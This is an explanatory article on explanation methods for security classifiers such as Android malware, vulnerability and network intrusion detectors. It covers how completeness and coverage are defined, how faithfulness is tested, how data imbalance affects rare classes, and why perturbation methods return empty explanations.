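# Explaining rare and anomalous inputs in security classifiers

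## What do these classifiers decide, and what does explaining a decision involve?

A security classifier is a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort files, network traffic or source code into classes such as "benign" and "malicious". Many are neural networks, which output a label or a score without giving a reason. Researchers therefore pair the classifier with an explanation method, a second program that takes an input and the classifier's decision on it and returns the parts of the input that most influenced the decision. Because attackers choose their own inputs, security teams want a valid explanation for every input. Security papers call this property completeness, and *explanation coverage* is the share or range of inputs for which a method gives a valid explanation.

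### Three classifiers

Drebin+ decides whether an Android app is benign or malicious. It is one of four systems that Warnecke, Arp and colleagues rebuilt to compare explanation methods in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019). Its input is a row of thousands of zeros and ones. Each position stands for something an app may contain, such as a permission, a hardware requirement, a suspicious function call or a network address, and a 1 means the app has it. A neural network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons uses this row to classify the app. The team trained it on three quarters of 129,013 apps. It classified 98.0% of the remaining quarter correctly, with a recall of 92.4% (recall is the share of a class's true members that the classifier finds).

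A network intrusion detector usually classifies flows, which are statistical summaries of individual exchanges between machines. Arreche and Abdallah (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security*, trained neural networks on several public collections of flows. CICIDS-2017 has 78 features per flow, including the destination port, the mean packet length and the number of bytes sent in each direction. NSL-KDD has 41, including the length of the connection, whether a login succeeded, and how many connections went to the same host in the past two seconds. The networks label each flow as normal traffic or a type of attack, with seven classes in total for CICIDS-2017 and five for NSL-KDD. However, Subasi, Cree and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection*, argue that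 a working detector typically has to decide only whether there is an attack, and they merge all attacks into one class.

VulDeePecker looks for vulnerabilities in C and C++ source code. A preprocessing step slices the code into short snippets, replaces names chosen by the programmer with placeholders such as VAR0 and FUN0, and cuts or pads each snippet to 50 tokens (words and symbols of code). The network then labels the snippet vulnerable or not. Warnecke and colleagues used 39,757 snippets, 10,444 of them vulnerable, and their version reached an accuracy of 90.8% and a recall of 80.2%.

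The form of the input limits what an explanation can contain. An explanation of a flow classifier's decision may include the mean packet length but never the command inside the packet, and an explanation of VulDeePecker's decision cannot include tokens that the preprocessing cut off.

### What people do with an explanation

The most obvious use of an explanation is triage. *SoK* (Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, 2022), a review that includes experiments, gives the example of a port scan, in which an attacker tries many ports on a machine to find an open one. If the explanation of the alert lists many connections, short durations and few successful logins, it matches what an analyst knows about port scans, and the alert deserves attention. If it lists something irrelevant, the analyst has grounds to suspect a false alarm.

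In *SoK*, a separate review of 75 security studies, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2023) distinguish a model's users from its designers. Designers use explanations to look for the causes of misclassifications and to check that the model relies on meaningful features. In all four of their systems, Warnecke and colleagues found features unrelated to security that contributed strongly to the predictions. A classifier that relies on such features can score well on its test data and fail on traffic from another network.

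The practical benefit to analysts is less clear. Nadeem and colleagues found user studies in only 14% of the cases they reviewed, although most of the work aimed to help users directly. Subasi and colleagues conclude that feature-based explanations are too inconsistent to be of practical use and that they suggest no course of action. They also found that decision trees, whose rules a person can follow from root to leaf, did as well as neural networks on the two intrusion datasets they tried. This is a fair objection to adding an explanation method where a readable model would do, but it is weaker for raw bytecode or source code, which are much harder to capture in a small tree.

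### Attributions

For an input $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_d)$, most methods in this literature return an attribution, a vector $r = (r_1, \ldots, r_d)$ with one number per input feature. A positive $r_i$ means that feature $i$ counted towards the decision, and a negative $r_i$ means that it counted against the decision.

Suppose a classifier labels a flow "port scan", and the method returns +0.6 for the number of recent connections to the same host, +0.3 for the rate of rejected connections and −0.1 for the number of bytes sent. The first two features counted towards the label, the first twice as much as the second, and the third counted weakly against it. These numbers are not probabilities, and they apply only to this flow. When there are dozens or thousands of features, an analyst will look at the top ten or so, so their ranking matters more than the exact values.

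The methods differ in how they compute $r$. A toy malware classifier with two features, "may send text messages" ($x_1$) and "contacts an unknown server" ($x_2$), helps to compare them. It outputs 1 (malicious) only when an app has both features, so $f(x) = x_1 x_2$. The decision to explain is for an app that has both.

### Black-box methods: perturb, query, fit

A black-box method only queries the classifier and observes its outputs, so it works on any type of classifier. LIME is the basic version. It makes a series of perturbations of the input (altered copies $\tilde{x}_1, \ldots, \tilde{x}_l$) by setting randomly chosen features to 0. It then obtains the classifier's output for each copy and looks for the linear function $g$ that best reproduces those outputs:

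$$\arg\min_{g} \sum_{i=1}^{l} \pi_x(\tilde{x}_i)\,\bigl(f(\tilde{x}_i) - g(\tilde{x}_i)\bigr)^2$$

The weight $\pi_x(\tilde{x}_i)$ is larger for copies that are closer to the original, and the coefficients of $g$ are the attribution. In the toy case there are four possible copies, with outputs 1, 0, 0 and 0. With equal weights the best fit is $g = -0.25 + 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$, which gives each feature 0.5. For the app, $g$ is 0.75 while the classifier's output is 1, because a linear function cannot represent "only if both". LIME's attribution always describes $g$. Sampling adds a second approximation. Warnecke and colleagues used 500 copies per input, a tiny fraction of the combinations that thousands of binary features allow.

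KernelSHAP, the black-box version of a family of methods called SHAP, follows the same three steps but weights the copies differently. According to Bhusal and colleagues, it gives each copy the weight that its combination of features has in the calculation of a Shapley value, rather than a weight based on closeness to the original. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payout fairly among players. Here the features are the players, and a feature's value is the average change in output when it is added, taken over all combinations of the others. In the toy classifier, adding $x_1$ changes the output by 0 on its own and by 1 when $x_2$ is already present, so its value is 0.5. The exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of features, so KernelSHAP samples too.

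LEMNA's designers built it for security data and tried to repair two weaknesses of LIME, the single straight line and the assumption that features act independently. It approximates the classifier with a mixture $g$, which adds up several linear functions ($K$ in number), each with its own weight:

$$g(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,(b_k \cdot x + e_k)$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of function $k$ in the mixture, $b_k$ holds its coefficients and $e_k$ is random noise. A further constraint, the fused lasso, pushes neighbouring features towards similar coefficients. This suits code, where a token means little without the tokens beside it, but it also makes the explanation less precise. On one malicious Android app, Warnecke and colleagues counted the instructions with a relevance above 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. LEMNA returned 2,048, too many for anyone to examine for a single alert, while a white-box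 method returned 14.

### White-box methods: reading the network

White-box methods use the classifier's internal parameters. The ones in this section require a neural network and access to it. That access is often available, since the same system can compute both the prediction and the explanation.

The simplest of them, usually called Gradients, takes the derivative of the output with respect to each feature, $r_i = \partial y / \partial x_i$. This measures how much the output would change if the feature changed slightly, and in the toy case it gives 1 for each feature. But the effect of a slight change can be the wrong thing to measure. Suppose the toy classifier instead needs only one of the two features, $f(x) = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$. For an app with both features, the output is already at its maximum, so a small change to either feature has no effect and both derivatives are 0.

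Integrated Gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline $x'$, a reference input that is often a vector of zeros, and adding up the derivatives along the straight path from the baseline to the input:

$$r_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

For the "either is enough" classifier, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so each feature receives 0.5. The original "only if both" classifier also gives each feature 0.5. In both cases, the attributions add up to the difference between the output for the app and the output for the baseline. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over a fixed number of steps. Warnecke and colleagues used 64 steps, and 256 for VulDeePecker. The attributions depend on the choice of baseline because they explain why the output differs from the baseline's output.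 An app with no features is a natural baseline, but a flow whose statistics are all 0 is a stranger choice because no such traffic exists.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts at the other end. It takes the output score as the total relevance and passes it backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. Each neuron hands its relevance to the neurons that feed it, roughly in proportion to what each contributed. A neuron with relevance 0.8 and two inputs that contributed 3 and 1 would pass back 0.6 and 0.2. The total has to stay the same in every layer:

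$$\sum_i r_i^1 = \sum_i r_i^2 = \cdots = \sum_i r_i^L$$

DeepLift also works backwards through the network, but it compares the network's activity on the input with that on a reference input $x'$. Its attributions must sum to the difference between the two outputs, $\sum_i r_i = f(x) - f(x')$, as they do for Integrated Gradients. Warnecke and colleagues left DeepLift out of their comparison because they considered the two methods so closely related.

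Explanation methods are less interchangeable than toy examples suggest. One snippet from the VulDeePecker data reserves a buffer for 50 characters, fills a second one with 100, and uses memmove to copy all 100 into the first. Integrated Gradients marks wmemset, the call that fills the second buffer, as important for the verdict "vulnerable", while LIME marks memmove and gives wmemset a negative value. Warnecke and colleagues compared methods by deleting the top-ranked features and measuring how far the classifier's score fell. Integrated Gradients did best on average across the four systems, followed by LRP. But a human reader would probably prefer LIME's explanation of the snippet above, since the overflow happens at memmove. An explanation's faithfulness, the degree to which it identifies the features the classifier used, can differ from its agreement with an expert, because a classifier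 can reach the right verdict from the wrong tokens.

### One decision or many

The explanations discussed so far are local, meaning that each accounts for one decision on one input. A global explanation summarises how the classifier decides over many inputs. It can be built from local ones. For Integrated Gradients and LRP, Arreche and Abdallah computed attributions for every flow in a sample, then summed each feature's scores to produce a single ranking. The same method can therefore be classed as local or global. Subasi and colleagues list SHAP among the global methods, while Bhusal and colleagues list it among the local ones, and both usages are common.

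### Rare, anomalous and corner-case inputs

Three sorts of input put an explanation method under strain, and they are easy to run together.

A rare input belongs to a class or pattern that is scarce in the training data. For example, CICIDS-2017 contains only a handful of flows from Heartbleed, an attack that reads a server's memory through a flaw in its encryption software. An anomalous input is unlike the training data, whether or not it is malicious. *MTS-DVGAN* (2023), a paper on anomaly detection, reports 38 kinds of attack in NSL-KDD, 24 in the training set and 14 only in the test set. Those 14 are anomalous for any classifier trained on the training set, and so is harmless traffic from a backup program that nobody ran during data collection. A corner case is a possible but extreme input, such as an empty or oversized file. Warnecke and colleagues encountered one with DAMD, an Android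 detector that processes an app's bytecode instruction by instruction. The largest app had 530,000 features, and LEMNA took about an hour to explain it.

Whether an input is rare or anomalous depends on the classifier as well as the input. A Heartbleed flow is rare for a model trained on a few such flows. Some designers leave these flows out of the training data, and for their models a Heartbleed flow is anomalous.

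### How skewed the data are

*XAI-based Feature Selection for Improved Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) gives class shares for a version of CICIDS-2017 with 2,775,364 flows and seven labels, both matching the version Arreche and Abdallah used. The survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) reports that the dataset has duplicated packets, wrongly constructed flows, incoherent timestamps and labelling problems. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) starts from a corrected release and also removes exact duplicates and flows with conflicting labels. The table compares the two versions of the dataset.

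| Class | Share of 2,775,364 flows | Flows after correction and cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.442% | 1,432,904 |
| Denial of service | 9.104% | 171,634 (and 95,144 distributed) |
| Port scan | 5.726% | 7,695 |
| Brute force | 0.498% | 6,933 |
| Web attack | 0.157% | 104 |
| Botnet | 0.071% | 736 |
| Infiltration | 0.001% | 36 |
| Heartbleed | no separate class | 11 |

Cleaning removes a much larger share of some attacks than of others. Port scans fall from about 159,000 flows in the first version to fewer than 8,000 in the second, presumably because a scan produces many identical records. Web attacks fall from over 4,000 to 104. Of these, 72 are used for training and 32 for testing, so one misclassified test flow lowers recall by about three percentage points. The experiments omit infiltration and Heartbleed. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) documents that class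 sizes also vary because papers merge, subsample or ignore classes of CICIDS-2017 in different ways, and so test on different datasets under the same name. Results for "web attacks" may therefore not be comparable between papers.

NSL-KDD is older and less imbalanced overall, but its rarest classes are just as rare. Of the 125,973 training records, according to *Deteccion de intrusiones en redes mediante algoritmos de aprendizaje automatico* (2025), 53.4% are normal, 36.4% are denial-of-service attacks and 9.3% are probes. Remote-to-local attacks, in which an outsider gains access to a machine, make up 0.79%. User-to-root attacks, in which someone with an ordinary account takes over the whole machine, make up 0.04%, or 52 records. By the counts in *A Review of Various Datasets for Machine Learning Algorithm-Based Intrusion Detection System* (2025), remote-to-local attacks make up about 12%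 of the test set, about fifteen times their share of the training set. Sources disagree on whether the test set has 67 or 200 user-to-root attacks, so small differences in recall on that class are hard to interpret. *Improving the Reliability of Network Intrusion Detection Systems through Dataset Integration* (2021) notes that NSL-KDD is more balanced than one would expect real traffic to be.

With data like these, overall accuracy is close to useless as a guide to the rare classes. A classifier that missed every web attack, botnet flow and infiltration in the table's first column, and made no other mistake, would still be right 99.77% of the time. Subasi and colleagues recommend two other measures for the attack-or-not decision. Balanced accuracy is the average of the recall on attacks and the recall on benign traffic. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four possible outcomes,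 true and false positives (TP, FP) and true and false negatives (TN, FN):

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for random guessing. If 10 of 10,000 flows are attacks, and a detector catches 5 of them and raises 20 false alarms, its accuracy is 0.9975, its balanced accuracy is 0.75 and its MCC is only 0.32.

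### Wrong where it matters

Recent classifiers have the same problem. In *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated*, Wang (2026) trained five modern classifiers on 100,000 flows sampled from CICIDS-2017 and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. The best single model, a random forest (a large collection of decision trees), had an accuracy of 0.995, but its average recall on the rare classes was 0.752. Wang defines these as classes that each make up less than 5% of the data (botnets, brute force and web attacks). Combining the five models lowered rare-class recall to between 0.563 and 0.684, at practically the same accuracy.

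Even 0.75 may overstate performance on some classes, since it is an average. Under one of the combination rules, recall was 0.953 for brute force, 0.265 for web attacks and 0.043 for botnets, so the combined system missed about 96% of botnet flows. (Those three figures average 0.42, but Wang gives a rare-class recall of 0.563 for the same rule, so the reported average seems to include other classes.) The estimates are also rough. If the sample kept the proportions of the full dataset, it held only around 70 botnet flows before it was split into training and test data, and recall on web attacks varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.31. I would not rely on the second decimal place of any of these numbers, but the gap between 0.995 and the recall on botnets is far too large to be noise.

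When the classifier labels a botnet flow "normal", an explanation method explains that decision, so a perfectly faithful attribution lists the features that counted towards "normal" and looks like the explanation of ordinary traffic. It may still help a designer who already knows the label is wrong and wants to find out why, but the analyst on duty gets no alert and so has no reason to ask for an explanation. The choice of classifier further limits which explanation methods can be used, because Wang's best model on the rare classes was a random forest, and Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLift all need a neural network.

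## What must hold for an explanation method to cover every input?

Warnecke and colleagues call an explanation method complete if it can generate a non-degenerate explanation for every possible input vector. A degenerate explanation, such as an attribution of all zeros, carries no information about the classifier's decision. They require the method to cover every input because, if it fails on malformed files or other corner cases, an attacker can deliberately build such a file and leave the analyst without a useful explanation.

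Arreche and Abdallah adopted the term for network intrusion detection, but they define it as the ability to correctly explain every potential traffic sample, including corner cases. This is a much stronger requirement than producing a non-degenerate output for every input. A program that ignored the classifier and returned random numbers would meet the weaker requirement, but almost none of its explanations would be correct.

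The difference matters because Arreche and Abdallah, citing Warnecke and colleagues, also hold that white-box methods are complete by nature and so don't need to be tested sample by sample. The original claim was only that several white-box methods avoid degenerate results because they compute their attributions directly from the network's weights. That doesn't make the attributions correct. Warnecke (2024), in *Security Viewpoints on Explainable Machine Learning*, returns to the VulDeePecker snippet that copies 100 characters into a buffer for 50. Integrated Gradients marks wmemset as a reason for the verdict "vulnerable", whereas LRP marks memmove and counts wmemset against the verdict. Both methods use the same network parameters but define relevance differently, so they can disagree without a bug in either. An analyst who wants to know whether wmemset supported the verdict still gets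 opposite answers.

Singh, Cyras and colleagues (2025) distinguish completeness from soundness in *Correct Explanations and How to Define Them*. An explanation method is complete if it can give an explanation for the model's output on any input, and sound if its explanations correctly describe how the model behaves. Arreche and Abdallah's "completeness" requires both properties.

### Four levels of validity

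At a minimum, the method must return some output for every input. A method that crashes or runs out of memory on an oversized file fails this requirement. SHAP met it on a benign Android app that Warnecke and colleagues tested, but the number it returned for each feature was zero. For the same app and classifier, Gradients ranked the touchscreen, the launcher category and the internet permission highest.

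The output must also not be degenerate, though degeneracy is hard to define. Warnecke's thesis calls an explanation degenerate if it comes from an ill-posed optimisation problem (one whose data do not determine a meaningful solution) and therefore consists of zeros, undefined values or one constant for all features. This definition misses some empty explanations. The Gradients method solves no optimisation problem, yet it returns only zeros wherever the classifier's output is flat, as it did for the toy classifier that needs only one of two features. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients, gives a one-feature example of the same failure. Checking only the values would not work either, because 0.5 for each feature is a constant but is the right answer for the toy classifier that needs both. It seems better to ask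 whether the output carries information about the decision, whatever produced it.

An explanation can be detailed and still be unfaithful. *eX-NIDS* (2025) had large language models explain in prose why a flow was malicious. With a basic prompt, the models often cited feature values that were missing from the prompt or differed from those in it. One explanation gave unusually high time-to-live values of 254 and 255 as a reason (time to live limits how many machines may forward a packet). The language model never received those values, so it could have matched the classifier's reasons only by luck, even though the explanation reads like something an analyst would write. GPT-4 almost always referred to features that were present, while Llama 3 did so only about 80% of the time.

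A faithful explanation can still give an analyst nothing to act on. Explanations of VulDeePecker's decisions highlight many semicolons, brackets and equality signs, which Warnecke and colleagues take as a sign that the network has overfitted to its training data. If they are right, the explanations are faithful, but a highlighted semicolon doesn't help an analyst repair a buffer overflow. Highlighted placeholders are worse because they can mislead. The preprocessing replaces numbers with tokens such as INT0, so an analyst who takes these tokens for the buffer sizes of 50 and 100 will think the network compared the two sizes, which it could not have done.

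The explanations for GoldDream, a family of Android malware, are an example of explanation at the highest level. For every GoldDream app in the data, LRP and Integrated Gradients pick out the same sequence of instructions. The sequence is part of a function that intercepts incoming text messages and calls, stores the details in local files and later sends them to an outside server. An analyst can check the explanation by reading that function.

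Few researchers have tested this level. Subasi and colleagues found that existing studies of intrusion detection do not assess whether feature-based explanations are useful. *SoK: Timestamps Are Not a Time Model* (2026), a review of detectors that run on individual machines, argues that analysts need explanations they can check, ideally a derivation that links the alert to the events and rules behind it. Among programs that reason about the timing of events, it found only one, WhyMon, that documents a derivation which someone can check outside the program. *Tabular Diffusion based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) tries another route, the counterfactual explanation, which is an altered version of the flow that the classifier would put in a different class. The altered flow should be realistic and differ from the original in few features, so that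 an analyst can turn the difference into a countermeasure. (In that paper, "valid" means only that the altered flow lands in the intended class.)

Faithfulness comes first for an analyst who wants to know whether an alert is false, or a designer looking for a feature that the model should not rely on. LIME's explanation of the VulDeePecker snippet could help a programmer fix the bug even if the network relied on something else, but the programmer would then have learned only about the code, not the classifier.

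### Testing faithfulness by removing features

Nobody can look up which features a neural network "really" used, so Warnecke and colleagues rely on deleting the top-ranked ones. Descriptive accuracy is the score that the classifier still gives its original class without the $k$ features ranked highest:

$$DA_k(x, f) = f(x \mid x_1 = 0, \ldots, x_k = 0)_c$$

Here $x_1, \ldots, x_k$ are the top-ranked features and $c$ is the original class. Despite the name, a lower score is better, because the score should drop sharply if the removed features are the ones that mattered. For Android apps and PDF files described by binary features, removing a feature means setting it to 0. For bytecode, the team replaced the instruction with one that does nothing.

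To compare methods, Warnecke and colleagues averaged the scores over each dataset for increasing $k$ and took the area under the resulting curve, where lower is better. On DAMD, the bytecode classifier, Integrated Gradients scored 0.499, LRP 0.504, Gradients 0.858 and LEMNA 0.983. They rate the first three, all white-box methods, as complete, but Gradients scored much worse than the other two, so a method can be complete in their sense and still do badly on faithfulness.

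*PROVEX* (2025) applies a close relative of this test to an anomaly detector that works on provenance graphs, which record how the processes and files on a machine interact. An explanation here is a small part of the graph. The evaluation has two measures:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{removed}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{kept}}$$

$P_{\text{removed}}$ is the model's probability after removing the explanation from the graph, and $P_{\text{kept}}$ is its probability when only the explanation remains. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good. *PROVEX* reports a comprehensiveness of 0.82 and a sufficiency of 0.15, and assesses usefulness to humans separately.

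The toy classifiers show why one measure is not enough. Suppose an app has both features and the explanation names only $x_1$. If the classifier needs both features, removing $x_1$ drops the output from 1 to 0, so comprehensiveness is perfect, but $x_1$ alone also gives 0, so sufficiency is the worst possible. If either feature is enough, the scores are reversed, because removing $x_1$ changes nothing and $x_1$ alone reproduces the full output. In both cases the explanation omits one of the two relevant features but still scores perfectly on one measure. Descriptive accuracy corresponds to comprehensiveness, so it can underrate explanations when a classifier has redundant evidence.

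Removing features can also make an input unnatural. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the score may then drop simply because the network has never seen anything like it. They could not find an empirical test that separated this effect from faults in the model or the explanation method, so they turned to axioms. The problem is probably worse for network traffic than for images, because setting a few of a flow's statistics to zero can describe traffic that could never occur.

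*Position: XAI Needs Formal Notions of Explanation Correctness* raises the separate objection that popular faithfulness metrics reward attributions to features that are independent of what the model is meant to predict. A model may well use such a feature, for instance to cancel out noise in another feature, and an explanation that names it is then faithful. But an analyst who reads the top features as signs of an attack would be misled.

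Arreche and Abdallah use "descriptive accuracy" to mean a test of a whole dataset. They drop the top 5, 10, 25, 50 or 70 features from the data, train and test the model without them, and measure how far its accuracy falls. Rare inputs barely affect the result. Infiltration makes up about 0.001% of the flows in CICIDS-2017, so losing a feature that only infiltration depends on could lower accuracy by about a thousandth of a percentage point.

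### Completeness and coverage in other papers

According to the survey *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), papers on explanation use the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. In this literature, "completeness" has at least two other meanings.

Sundararajan and colleagues define completeness as the axiom that attributions must add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, which Integrated Gradients and DeepLift satisfy.

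*Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) also calls the completeness axiom "efficiency", which adds to the confusion because Warnecke and colleagues use that word for run-time. The axiom guarantees that the attributions sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline, but an empty explanation can satisfy it too. If the baseline is a vector of zeros and the input is an app with no features, Integrated Gradients returns only zeros, which is the correct sum because the two outputs are the same.

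The axiom also does not determine which feature gets the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zeros and the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the path from the baseline. Shapley values give each feature 0.5. Both attributions satisfy the axiom, and Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring one is somewhat subjective.

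*Explainability-based Metrics to Help Cyber Operators Find and Correct Misclassified Cyberattacks* (2023) uses "completeness" in yet another sense. An explanation is complete if it includes every important cause of the decision, and correct if the features it names really are causes. On some public datasets, explanations tended to name all the important causes only when they listed a large number of features, so an analyst who reads only the top ten could miss some. Completeness in this sense is independent of explanation coverage, since a method could return a non-degenerate explanation for every flow and leave out an important cause each time.

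"Coverage" has a rival meaning too, from a method called Anchors. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, in *Anchors*, explain a decision with a rule instead of a list of numbers. For a port scan, the rule might be "more than 100 recent connections to the same host, and most of them rejected". Two quantities describe a rule $A$ for an input $x$:

$$\text{prec}(A) = \Pr\bigl(f(z) = f(x) \mid A \text{ applies to } z\bigr), \qquad \text{cov}(A) = \Pr(A \text{ applies to } z)$$

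The inputs $z$ are perturbations of $x$. As *MAnchors* (2025) restates the method, Anchors looks for the rule with the largest coverage among those that reach a chosen precision with high probability. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) gives the default tolerance as 0.05, or a precision of at least 0.95. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) similarly uses "coverage" for the set of instances that an explanation explains.

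A rule's coverage in this sense is different from a method's explanation coverage, which is the share of inputs the method can explain. If Anchors found a precise rule for every flow in a dataset, and each rule applied to 1% of the perturbed copies, each rule would have a coverage of 0.01, but the method would still explain every flow. Low rule coverage can even be a good sign for a rare attack, because an accurate rule may fit only a few inputs.

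### All inputs or most inputs

Write $V(x) = 1$ if the method gives a valid explanation for input $x$, at whichever of the four levels one has chosen. The universal requirement is that $V(x) = 1$ for every $x$. The statistical requirement is weaker:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\bigl(V(x) = 1\bigr) \geq 1 - \varepsilon$$

where $D$ is a distribution of inputs, in practice whatever the test set was drawn from, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated share of failures. Both security teams define completeness universally and then measure it statistically. Warnecke and colleagues report the share of each dataset for which the black-box methods get usable perturbations. Arreche and Abdallah report the share of a batch that passes a class-change test, in which altering the top features must change the predicted class.

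Averages also don't show how failures are distributed. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) defines a measure for a single input and a global measure that averages it over a distribution. For Anchors, the global measure is the average precision of the rules. An average of 0.95 could mean that every rule has a precision of 0.95, or that 95% of inputs have perfect rules and the other 5%, which could be the rare attacks, have rules that are almost always wrong.

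A security setting needs the universal requirement because an attacker does not have to draw inputs from $D$. If a method fails on one input in a million, this hardly matters for ordinary traffic, but an attacker who finds a failing input can send it repeatedly, and the method will fail every time. The statistical version is enough for a designer who only wants to know what a model usually relies on.

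The requirement to cover every input can be narrowed somewhat. Warnecke and colleagues ask for all possible input vectors, but many vectors correspond to nothing an attacker could send. For example, no flow has a mean packet length greater than its maximum packet length. Covering every vector that some real file, flow or program can produce would be enough, although no one has a list of those vectors.

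Testing cannot prove even this narrower version, although a single failure would refute it. Mimicus+, the PDF classifier in the same comparison, has only 135 binary features, but these allow $2^{135}$ (about $4 \times 10^{40}$) different vectors, and its dataset holds 10,000 files. A proof has to come from the method's formula, which is possible for some properties. For example, the attributions of Integrated Gradients add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline, so they cannot all be zero when those outputs differ. This rules out one kind of degenerate explanation for every input except those whose output equals the baseline's, apart from a small numerical error because programs approximate the integral.

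Some methods also offer proofs closer to faithfulness. An abductive explanation is a set of feature values that guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take. Cooper and Amgoud show that when features depend on each other, as packet statistics do, ignoring those dependencies can produce a very large number of redundant explanations. They propose versions that a program can compute over all possible inputs or only over collected ones. Only versions computed over all possible inputs support claims about inputs that nobody has collected. Attributions in general have no comparable proof of faithfulness, and whether an analyst can act on an explanation is not a mathematical property.

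Only the statistical requirement can be checked for these levels, and the result depends heavily on the sample. If a method gives valid explanations for all of 10,000 randomly chosen flows, one can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.03% of flows from the same source. A method that failed on every infiltration flow in CICIDS-2017 would be well within that limit, and the random sample would most likely contain no infiltration flows. Testing each class separately is better, but rare classes have little data. The cleaned version of the dataset has 36 infiltration flows, and even if a method explained all 36 correctly, one could be 95% confident only that it fails on fewer than about 8% of such flows.

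## Why do some methods return an empty explanation?

The zeros that SHAP returned for a benign Android app came from how the method works, not from a software fault. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA all switch off randomly chosen features in copies of the input, then fit a simple function to the labels the classifier gives those copies. If the classifier labels copies without the permission to send text messages "benign" more often than copies with it, the permission gets a positive number. If every copy gets the same label, the function has no differences to fit, and every feature gets a zero.

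### When every copy gets the same label

Suppose that $f(\tilde{x}_i) = c$ for every copy in LIME's equation. The constant function $g(x) = c$ then has an error of 0, and all its coefficients are 0. When the input has more features than there are copies, other functions also reach an error of 0, so the copies alone don't determine which function LIME chooses. Warnecke and colleagues' version of LIME penalises non-zero coefficients, which favours the constant function.

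LEMNA can return noise instead of an empty explanation. *Don't Paint It Black* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the same study, gives an example with handwritten digits. A network keeps classifying an image as the digit 1 whichever pixels LEMNA blanks out, and LEMNA then produces a random explanation. This is arguably worse than a row of zeros, which an analyst can recognize as a failure.

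A malicious verdict can cause the same problem if the classifier has redundant evidence. Suppose an app has $k$ suspicious features, any one of which is enough for the verdict "malicious", and the method removes each feature with probability 1/2. A copy becomes benign only if it loses all $k$:

$$\Pr(\text{label changes}) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k$$

For $k = 3$, about 62 of the 500 copies (12.5%) change label. For $k = 5$, about 16 do (3.1%). For $k = 10$, the share falls to 0.1%, and there is a 61% chance that no copy changes label. As the evidence against the app increases, fewer copies change label, so a black-box method can find less.

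The explanation weakens gradually before it becomes empty. If the copies are weighted equally, each of the $k$ sufficient features should receive $(1/2)^{k-1}$, the difference in average output between copies that have it and copies that lack it. Random sampling adds an error of roughly $2\sqrt{2^{-k}/n}$ for $n$ copies, so the ratio of the difference to the error is about $\sqrt{n/2^k}$. With 500 copies, this ratio is about 4 for $k = 5$ and about 1 for $k = 9$, where a suspicious feature no longer stands out from a harmless one. Each additional sufficient feature doubles the number of copies needed to keep the ratio the same.

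Benign inputs are harder, because switching features off rarely makes an app look malicious. Warnecke and colleagues attribute this to an imbalance in the data, where a few features make a sample malicious and a large variety make it benign. For DAMD, the bytecode classifier, a copy would have to contain a specific sequence of malicious instructions, and blanking out instructions at random is very unlikely to produce one. The smallest sample in DAMD's data is benign and eight bytes long, which allows only 256 combinations of "on" and "off". According to the preprint, none of these is labeled malicious, so making more copies would not help, although it would for the app with five suspicious features.

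Methods that don't rely on random sampling can also return an empty explanation. Quantitative Input Influence, another black-box method, measures how often the class changes when one feature takes a random value. Warnecke and colleagues point out that with binary features this reduces to flipping the feature, which scores 1 if the class changes and 0 if it doesn't. If an app has two features that are each enough to produce its class, both score 0, because flipping one leaves the other in place and the class doesn't change.

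### How often the copies fall short

Warnecke and colleagues estimated how common the problem is in the 2020 version of their study. They perturbed samples from all four of their systems, making 500 copies per input for LIME and LEMNA, and counted how many copies the classifier put in the opposite class. Ideally, half the copies would fall there. They found that 5% (25 of 500) was sometimes enough for a non-degenerate explanation, and they counted inputs below that threshold as incomplete. As a check, the last column of the table weights the failures in the two classes by the class sizes given in the paper.

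| System | Benign samples above the floor | Malicious or vulnerable samples above the floor | Incomplete, as reported | Incomplete, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | 24.2% | 97.1% | 66.3% | 66% or 73%, see below |
| Mimicus+ | 73.5% | 98.9% | 14.2% | 13.8% |
| VulDeePecker | 90.5% | 99.8% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| DAMD | 5.9% | 94.8% | 44.9% | 41.3% |

The figure for VulDeePecker is exactly right, and the one for Mimicus+ is nearly right. The figure for DAMD is 3.6 points too high for a dataset of 863 benign and 1,260 malicious apps. The DAMD row in the preprint has almost the same gap, so the experiment probably used a slightly different mix of apps from the one described.

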